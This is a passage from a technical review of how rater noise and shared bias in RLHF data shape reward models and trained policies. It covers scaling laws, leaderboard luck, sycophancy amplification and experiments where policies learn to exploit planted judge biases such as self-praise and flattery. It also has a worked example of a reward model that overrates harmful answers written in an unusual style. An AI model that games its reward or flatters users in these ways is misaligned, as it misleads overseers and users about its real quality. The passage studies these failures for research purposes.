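As long as $J$ is positive, the average reward still favors right answers, and training moves in the right direction but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that moderate random noise mostly delayed training on arithmetic problems. The noise did not depend on what the model wrote, so the model could not learn to trigger it.

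The tolerance has limits. A Llama model in the same study as the Qwen model collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Noise also slows training, so the final model can be worse under a fixed training budget.

A reward model turns errors that happened once into errors that happen every time. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, and in 12 pairs one answer contains the phrase "in a nutshell". The raters don't care about the phrase, so each choice is a coin toss, and there is about a 2% chance that the answer with the phrase wins at least 10 of the 12. If it wins exactly 10, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices gives the phrase a bonus of $\ln(10/2)$, or 1.6 points. If the data contain a thousand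 such irrelevant features, around 19 will have a record this good by luck.

Nobody has a bias toward "in a nutshell", and a new group of raters would on average rate responses no higher for using it. But the trained reward model adds the bonus on every prompt where the response contains the phrase, so a policy that happens to produce it can be rewarded thousands of times. This affects the policy in the same way as a preference that all the raters share. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns in noisy preference data and policy optimization then amplifies them.

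Average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. A reward model could be almost exactly right about nearly all outputs but overrate 19 worthless phrases, and training will lead the optimized model to produce them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, makes the point formally. The important measure is the quality of the optimizer's chosen output compared with the best one available, and a small average error over the rated comparisons doesn't determine it.

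Experiments that draw new random noise for each rating can make noisy ratings look safer than they are. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, redraws its simulated noise each time a prompt comes up, and says that this does not model persistent blind spots.

Hu and Tang show the effect of stored errors in a simpler system with no reward model. Their Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions. The set stayed the same, so a rewrite that happened to suit those questions kept its inflated score. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on questions the loop had never used when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate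 could still be off by about 6 points. Drawing a new set every round may not improve the instructions, since the final gain was no higher in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

A stored error shrinks with more data, unlike a shared bias. If the phrase appeared in 1,200 comparisons instead of 12, the standard error of its bonus would fall from about 0.58 points to 0.06. The additional comparisons have to be new. Gao and colleagues found that four passes through the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

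Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, using a large gold reward model in place of human raters. Each round, they gathered preferences on the latest policy's outputs and trained a new reward model. Overoptimization shrank but did not disappear, and pooling the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Pooling helps for the same reason a larger survey does, but the new data also covered outputs that the earlier data lacked. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

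### How far a set of comparisons can go

If random errors in the data limit how hard developers can safely optimize, they will want to know how the limit moves as they buy more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain in true value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

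The model treats each possible output's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average when $n$ is large. Each half of the formula applies this fact to a pool of candidates, and the smaller pool limits the gain. First, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs and provide no information about the rest, so even an ideal policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, or of fewer if some are irrelevant to the prompt. Second, best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is close to $\ln N - 1$. A budget of $K$ nats therefore allows on the order of $e^K$ candidates, and the best of $e^K$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above average.

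Returns to data diminish very quickly under this rule. If every output were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. The KL budget should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more nats, or roughly twice as many candidates in best-of-N. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

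Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each small model reached at any $N$. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80% and 57%. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-N with a mathematical approximation of KL-penalized training.

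The evidence is strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. A plain $\log M$ curve explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and the square root fit clearly better only for the two larger models trained on clean labels.

To test random error, Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the worse of two similar outputs was often labeled the winner. About a third of the labels (33.6%) differed from the clean ones, and because they stayed fixed throughout training, a reward model could memorize the errors. The same curve still fitted well, explaining roughly 95% to 96% of the variation. In their theory, noise changes the constant in front of the formula but not its shape, because an output that appears in many comparisons has a win rate close to what its quality warrants. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons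 in practice.

This result is good news for developers whose raters are merely inconsistent, but it has two limits. The researchers used the gold reward to find the best $N$ for each reward model, and a developer with only human ratings would need to collect more of them to do the same. The gold reward also has no human habits for the small models to learn, so the experiment covers only random error. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the next things to test.

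### Leaderboards: selection without training

Public rankings of AI models show the optimizer's curse in a setting where ranking the models doesn't change them. A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so it includes some luck, and the top model has probably had more luck than most. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this luck raised the top score. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to match the full number of tasks.

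Two of the 173 systems in a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, tied for first place with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 systems from one another.

The overstatement would be far larger if the entries were equally good and their errors were independent. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the highest of 173 such scores would be nearly five points too high on average. But most of the 173 entries are too weak to rank first by luck. All the entries also attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises every score and does little to change the order.

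Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks, on which 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it.

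The overstatement falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. A larger benchmark does not help if developers have tuned their systems to it or if the tasks have leaked into the training data. Xu and colleagues' correction covers only chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, so it does not account for either problem.

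## Shared rater bias when a policy is trained on ratings

If every household in a river survey overstates its willingness to pay by 35%, the benefit estimate is 35% too high. But if every rater gives every chatbot answer one point too many, the trained model is the same as it would have been without the error, because the best answer still has the highest rating and leads the others by the same margin.

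Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt shifts the KL-penalized objective by that constant whatever the policy does, so the best policy does not change. The constant can differ between prompts, so raters can be generous about poems and harsh about code without changing the best policy. Pairwise comparisons don't record this kind of error.

Raters might instead exaggerate every difference, so that all the rewards are 1.35 times too large. The objective becomes

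$$1.35\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

and dividing it by 1.35 gives the original objective with $1.35\beta$ in place of $\beta$. The error therefore acts like a 35% increase in optimization pressure. Developers who choose $\beta$ by trial and error would correct for it without knowing it was there. In best-of-N it has no effect, since only the order of the scores matters.

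It also has no effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm makes an answer more probable if its "advantage" is positive. As Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, write it, the advantage of answer $i$ is essentially

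$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, or of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6.

Suppose that raters score flattering answers half a point too high and blunt answers half a point too low. If half of the answers are flattering and half are blunt, the errors cancel, and the average rating correctly measures the model's average quality. But a flattering answer is still rated one point higher than an equally good blunt one, so training will favor it.

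| Error in the judgments | Effect on an estimated average | Effect on a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything too high by the same amount | Too high by that amount | None |
| Everything 35% too high | 35% too high | At most, 35% more optimization pressure |
| Too high with a trait and too low without it, averaging zero | None | The trait becomes more common |

### How training changes the mix of outputs

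How much more common the trait becomes follows from the solution to the KL-penalized objective, which Shapira and colleagues use to explain how training amplifies sycophancy. If the policy can be any distribution over outputs, the best one is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

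To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \ln Z\big]$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so that choice is optimal.

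Ideal training reweights the outputs the base policy could already produce. If one output scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^\beta$.

Let $g(x,y)$ measure any trait, for example by being 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting its average under the base policy, and remembering that $Z$ is the mean of $e^{\beta r}$, gives

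$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

A trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's outputs. This can happen even if nobody meant to reward the trait. For example, if confident answers are more often correct, a reward for correctness will also make the policy sound more confident.

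In the earlier example, one base answer in ten contained an invented citation, and raters scored those answers one point too high because of it. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of an invented citation by $e^\beta$. The share of answers with an invented citation rises from 10% to 23% at $\beta = 1$, 69% at $\beta = 3$ and 94% at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 5$, ratings are therefore 0.94 points too high on average.

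For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Here $p$ is the share of base outputs with the trait, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those outputs, and $m_0$ is its average over the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the trait is very rare. If the base policy invented a citation in one answer per million, the same bias at $\beta = 5$ would raise the rate to only about 148 per million. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is sure of a fact regardless of what the user believes, it has almost no sycophancy on that question for training to amplify.

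When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, and the change simplifies to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r) = \beta\,p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r \mid g=1] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r \mid g=0]\Big).$$

The quantity in parentheses is the reward tilt, the mean score of outputs with the trait minus the mean score of outputs without it. Under weak pressure, its sign alone determines whether the trait becomes more or less common.

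Under strong training, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose that every sycophantic answer scores 1, while 99 out of 100 corrective answers score 0 and the hundredth scores 5. The tilt toward sycophancy is 0.95, so gentle training increases sycophancy. Once $\beta$ is a little above 1, the rare excellent correction has enough weight that training makes the policy less sycophantic than it was at the start. If the two groups' scores were swapped, the tilt would be negative and no problem would show up in an audit of average scores, but strong training would increase sycophancy.

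Best-of-N works in much the same way. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than $y$. An output wins if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ candidates can be the winner. The change in the trait is therefore

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

If a tenth of outputs have the trait and their scores are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking, the highest-scoring candidate has the trait 15% of the time with two candidates, 19% with four and almost exactly 20% with sixteen. The rate levels off at 20% because a fifth of the outputs at every level of the top half have the trait. With many candidates, the rate depends on how common the trait is among the very highest scores.

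### How raters' choices become a reward tilt

A comparison between two flattering answers provides no direct information about whether raters favor flattery, and neither does a comparison between two blunt ones. The tilt comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues summarize these pairs in a single number, the mixed-pair bias statistic. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

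$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is a base output with the trait and $y_0$ is one without it. The fraction is the odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, a reward model with unlimited data learns a score difference equal to the log-odds for every pair, and $B$ is exactly the reward tilt.

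A mild preference in the votes can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose that raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of mixed pairs, whichever two answers they see. The odds are 1.5, the tilt is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points, and training multiplies the odds of flattery by $1.5^\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, training would raise a policy's rate of flattery from 10% to 46%.

Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can have the opposite sign from the majority of votes. Suppose nine out of ten flattering answers beat blunt ones 70% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Flattering answers then win 63% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.16, so gentle training would reduce flattery. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers, in which the preferences do not fit a Bradley–Terry model and $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted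 reward has a tilt of −0.07. They prove that the tilt must be positive if $B$ is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* that a developer cannot determine raters' average bias from their votes alone. In their model, each rater $k$ adds a personal bias $\theta_k$ to the quality of any answer with a given trait. Subtracting 1 from every rater's bias and adding 1 to the quality of every answer with the trait would leave all the ratings, and so the probabilities of all the votes, unchanged. If the raters have enough comparisons in common, a developer can still learn from the votes how much more biased one rater is than another.

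A policy trained on ratings receives the prompt but not the identity of the rater who will judge its answer. It therefore cannot learn any one rater's personal deviation, only preferences that depend on the prompt and the output. It can learn the raters' average bias, which agreement statistics do not detect because they measure differences between raters.

Raters might share a bias toward agreement because they find supportive answers more pleasant, even when they don't hold the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistaken beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions doesn't prevent the bias, because raters who favor whichever answer matches the prompt's opinion will reward agreement with both sides.

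Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could be another cause of shared bias. Raters under sustained stress may reward different answers than they otherwise would, and if stress pushes most of them in the same direction, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the shift, even when they work independently. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence that the effect has occurred in any model.

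Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strongly people preferred agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each answer validated the user's claim, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When ties were excluded, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It won about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

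Some of this preference is deserved, because users are often right. When a user's factual claim was valid, the preferred answer was more often the more validating of the two than the less validating, by 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that people generally like flattery and so teach it to models.

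The evidence from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is less reassuring about training than about raters. If the whole 59% preference were error and applied equally to every mixed pair, it would multiply the odds of a validating answer by about 6 at $\beta = 5$. A reward model trained on ratings that favor agreement where the user is right can also generalize to reward agreement where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not train models on the human comparisons.

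### Excellent ratings that make a bad target

The following invented example shows how ratings that would satisfy a survey researcher can still do damage. Each answer has a quality $q$ and a degree of flattery $a$. Across the base policy's answers, the two are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Raters like flattery slightly, but it actually makes an answer slightly worse:

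$$r = q + 0.2a, \qquad v = q - 0.2a.$$

The ratings have no random error, so their reliability is 1. The rating error, $r - v = 0.4a$, averages zero. The covariance of $r$ and $v$ is $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ and each has a variance of 1.04, so their correlation is 0.92.

Training multiplies the density of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. For quality,

$$e^{-q^2/2}\,e^{\beta q} \;\propto\; e^{-(q-\beta)^2/2},$$

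which is a normal distribution whose mean has moved from 0 to $\beta$. By the same calculation, mean flattery moves to $0.2\beta$. The average rating is therefore $\beta + 0.04\beta = 1.04\beta$, and the average true value is $\beta - 0.04\beta = 0.96\beta$.

So far the bias is almost harmless. The policy becomes more flattering, but true value keeps rising without limit, 92% as fast as the rating. More generally, if raters give flattery a weight of $w$ and each unit of flattery reduces true value by $c$, true value changes by $1 - wc$ for each unit of $\beta$. Training makes answers worse overall only if $wc$ is greater than 1, and here it is 0.04.

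But quality usually has a ceiling. An answer to a factual question can't become more correct once it is completely correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, let mean quality equal $\beta$ up to 2 and stay at 2 after that, while flattery keeps rising as before.

| Pressure $\beta$ | Mean quality | Mean flattery | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
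| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.40 | 1.60 |

From $\beta = 2$ to $\beta = 10$, the rating rises from 2.08 to 2.40 while true value falls from 1.92 to 1.60. This overoptimization occurs without any change in the raters or their bias. At $\beta = 50$ the answers would be no better than the base policy's, although their average rating would be 4.

A correlation of 0.92 does not indicate this, because it describes the base policy's answers, which differ a lot in quality and for which flattery matters little. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ increases, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward *under the current policy*. The same rule applies to true value, whose covariance with the reward is 0.96 at the start. Once every answer is at the ceiling, the answers differ only in flattery, which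 raises the rating and lowers the value. The covariance is then −0.04, and the correlation between rating and true value is −1.

A real policy would approach its ceiling gradually, so the peak would be less sharp. The example also keeps the raters' bias fixed, although training can produce answers that mislead raters more than the original ones did. It still shows that a small bias causes most of its harm after the policy has made the real improvements available to it. Ratings that are safe for a short training run on a hard task, where the model has a lot left to learn, could therefore be harmful if the run is longer or the task is easier.

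### Does the tilt predict what training does?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor sycophancy, using questions with known answers and some pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests an answer and admits to being unsure. In another, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that were factual, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

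The reward models gave higher average scores to the correction on most prompts, but to the answers that agreed with the user on roughly 30% to 40%. That proportion was similar for models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not fix the problem.

They then divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As $N$ increased, the winning answer was more often sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. The same language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

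The best-of-N result was not inevitable, even though the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the winners. The researchers measured the tilt on answers that another model wrote under instructions to agree or to correct, and it still predicted which way selection would go among answers written without such instructions. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, so part of the tilt could be a preference for an encouraging tone. The prompts also include a few questions without a wrong answer, such as the model's favorite color.

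Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias in simulated raters' votes to test whether it would carry through to the behavior of models trained on them. They signed each answer with a first name coded as a man's or a woman's and as white or Black, and sixty simulated raters compared the answers. On average, the raters' bias toward women's names was strong enough that an answer signed with one would beat an equally good answer signed with a man's name about 73% of the time. Their average bias toward Black-coded names was similar. Before direct preference optimization, the two models used each kind of name about equally often. Afterward, they signed with a woman's name 96% to 97% of the time and with a Black-coded name about 99% of the time.

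The second figure is striking because a third of the simulated raters leaned toward white-coded names. In pairs that differed only in the name, the Black-coded name won about two thirds of the votes. The policy converged almost entirely on the majority's preference instead of reproducing this split.

The same researchers also used comparisons by 227 real raters, who chose substantially longer answers about 73% of the time and chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, just as often. Training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385 and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The share of answers with Markdown hardly changed, rising from 58% to 62% in the smaller model, which is within the variation between runs, and from 56% to 57% in the larger one.

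Training can therefore affect two traits very differently even if they win equally often in the votes. One possible explanation is that some of the votes for formatted answers were really votes for longer ones, since the researchers adjusted the Markdown figures for length. The bias still remained in the reward implied by the trained policy, which predicted raters' votes better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they did not, so a preference can exist in the reward without showing up in what the model writes.

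Ferrara and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the bias separately and keeps it out of the policy. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the planted names and about half of the added length. Someone still has to name the trait in advance and decide how much of the preference for it is bias, because this can't be determined from the votes. Correcting only one trait can also shift the optimization pressure to another. When they applied an existing length correction at its published strength, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the share using Markdown rose to 70%.

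### Adding known biases to an AI judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two AI judges. The first scores an output against a rubric, and this clean score stands in for true value. The second checks only whether the output has a particular trait. The policy's reward is

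$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,g,$$

where $g$ is 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it is not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, a large bonus given that the clean score runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench). On each, they tested four biases separately: particular words or phrases, a friendly closing tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, meaning that the trait kept raising the reward while the clean score stalled or fell.

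Because the change can be gradual, they dated its onset to when the average gap between the biased and clean scores exceeded a threshold and the trait appeared in a large enough share of the top-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Task | Rewarded trait | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score | Score after training without the bias |
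|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

All six models did worse on the benchmark for their own task than a model trained without the bias. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark and 31.7 on the instructions benchmark. The two milder biases on health questions erased most of the improvement from training but did not leave the model worse than before. Self-praise left it well below its starting point on both tasks, even though the policy took longest to learn it.

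On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, some of the affected models' scores barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the same habits that training had encouraged. If so, an evaluation can miss the damage because its judge shares the bias.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, which is how soon the policy finds it, from its exploitability, which is how fast the trait then spreads. They explain discoverability with the odds ratio in the table, which compares how common the trait was among successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the trait was more common among successful outputs.

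Within each task, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. The covariance result may explain this. With CHERRL's reward, the tilt toward a trait is the bonus $\alpha$ plus the difference in average clean score between outputs with the trait and outputs without it. If self-praising outputs scored 0.3 lower on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 would leave a tilt of 0.2. A friendly closing in a health answer doesn't lower the rubric score, so the tilt toward it equals the full bonus.

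Six runs are not much evidence, and some of the researchers' results do not fit the pattern. They repeated two settings with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0 and report that lower odds ratios still went with later onsets. But at both values, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the health phrases and took hold much later, at steps 316 and 262 compared with 133 and 70. The two settings involve different tasks, so the odds ratio may be useful mainly for comparing traits within one task.

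Exploitability seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the trait. In most runs, the trait became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of the onset, but the three-part format spread much more slowly. When asked to produce each trait, Qwen3-4B succeeded 100% of the time with the words, 99% with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format.

The size of the bonus had more effect on when hacking began than on how fast it then progressed. Hacking with the health phrases began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. The share of top-scoring outputs with the phrases then rose from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% with each of the three bonuses. A smaller bias delayed the hacking but did not prevent it in these two settings.

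GRPO's formula may be part of the reason. Suppose eight answers in a group have equal clean scores and four of them have the trait, which earns a bonus of $\alpha$. The mean bonus and the standard deviation are both $\alpha/2$, so the four answers with the trait have an advantage of 1 and the others an advantage of −1, whatever the size of $\alpha$. A small bias is a small part of the advantage while answers differ in quality, but once they are equally good, the algorithm scales up whatever difference remains.

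Hacking never appeared in the other two settings. The friendly tone had no effect on training with instructions, and the three-part format had none on health questions. Wang and colleagues think these traits are so rare in those tasks that the model would need much longer to discover them, which would match the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance formula, but they did not train longer to check. Alternatively, the traits may have lowered the clean score enough to cancel the bonus, in which case more training would not make them appear.

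These two results matter as much as the six failures. On health questions, the policy exploited a bonus for a friendly tone by step 68, but the same bonus had no effect when the task was following instructions. You cannot tell from the judge alone whether a bias is dangerous, because that also depends on what the policy already writes and what it gives up by adopting the trait in that task.

CHERRL's biases are unusually easy to exploit because the second judge gives the full bonus whenever it detects the trait. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a less direct kind of bias. They selected 20 values from thousands, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They then had another model write a grading rubric for each value. Although nobody asked for sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting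 users even when the users are wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with rubrics that emphasized each value and rubrics that favored its opposite.

After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately with the user on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. This 3-point gap is small next to the effects in CHERRL, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce a gap. Rubrics for 20 values chosen at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. For the selected values, the gap was positive in all 20 pairs by step 250. It grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and was still widening when training stopped.

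## Outputs unlike those the raters judged

The national water survey by Moore and colleagues asked about policies that would raise a region's scores by up to seven points. An analyst could put a thirty-point improvement into the same formula and get a dollar figure, but no respondent voted on a change close to that large. Economists can usually avoid this problem by describing in the survey the change the agency is considering.

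Nobody knows in advance what the trained policy will write, and the reward model will have to score some outputs that are unlike anything the raters judged. Even if the raters made no mistakes, its scores for those outputs are guesses.

A small average error on the rated outputs is a poor guide to the quality of these guesses. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $v$ is the true value, the average size of the error under the trained policy $\pi$ is

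$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|r-v| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\,|r-v|\right].$$

If training makes an output 1,000 times more common, that output counts 1,000 times as much in the new average as in the old one. Training favors outputs with high scores, including those the reward model overrates most.

### A rare answer with a very high score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous. The base policy refuses 90% of the time, and a refusal has a true value of 1. Nearly all its other answers are harmful and in plain English, with a true value of 0. One answer in 10,000 is just as harmful but in a very unusual style. The reward model scores the refusals and the plain answers correctly, but it gives answers in the unusual style 3 points instead of 0.

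The average error on the base policy's answers is only 0.0003 points. If a developer tested the reward model on 1,000 random pairs of these answers, the unusual style would have an 18% chance of appearing. But KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of the unusual style, relative to a refusal, by $e^{2\beta}$.

| Pressure $\beta$ | Average score | Average true value | Share in the unusual style |
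|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.42 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 6 | 2.90 | 0.05 | 95% |

True value rises at first because training removes the plain harmful answers. Then the unusual style comes to dominate the outputs. In the earlier example, an invented citation that appeared in one answer per million hardly spread because its bonus was only one point. Here the error is large enough to offset the style's rarity.

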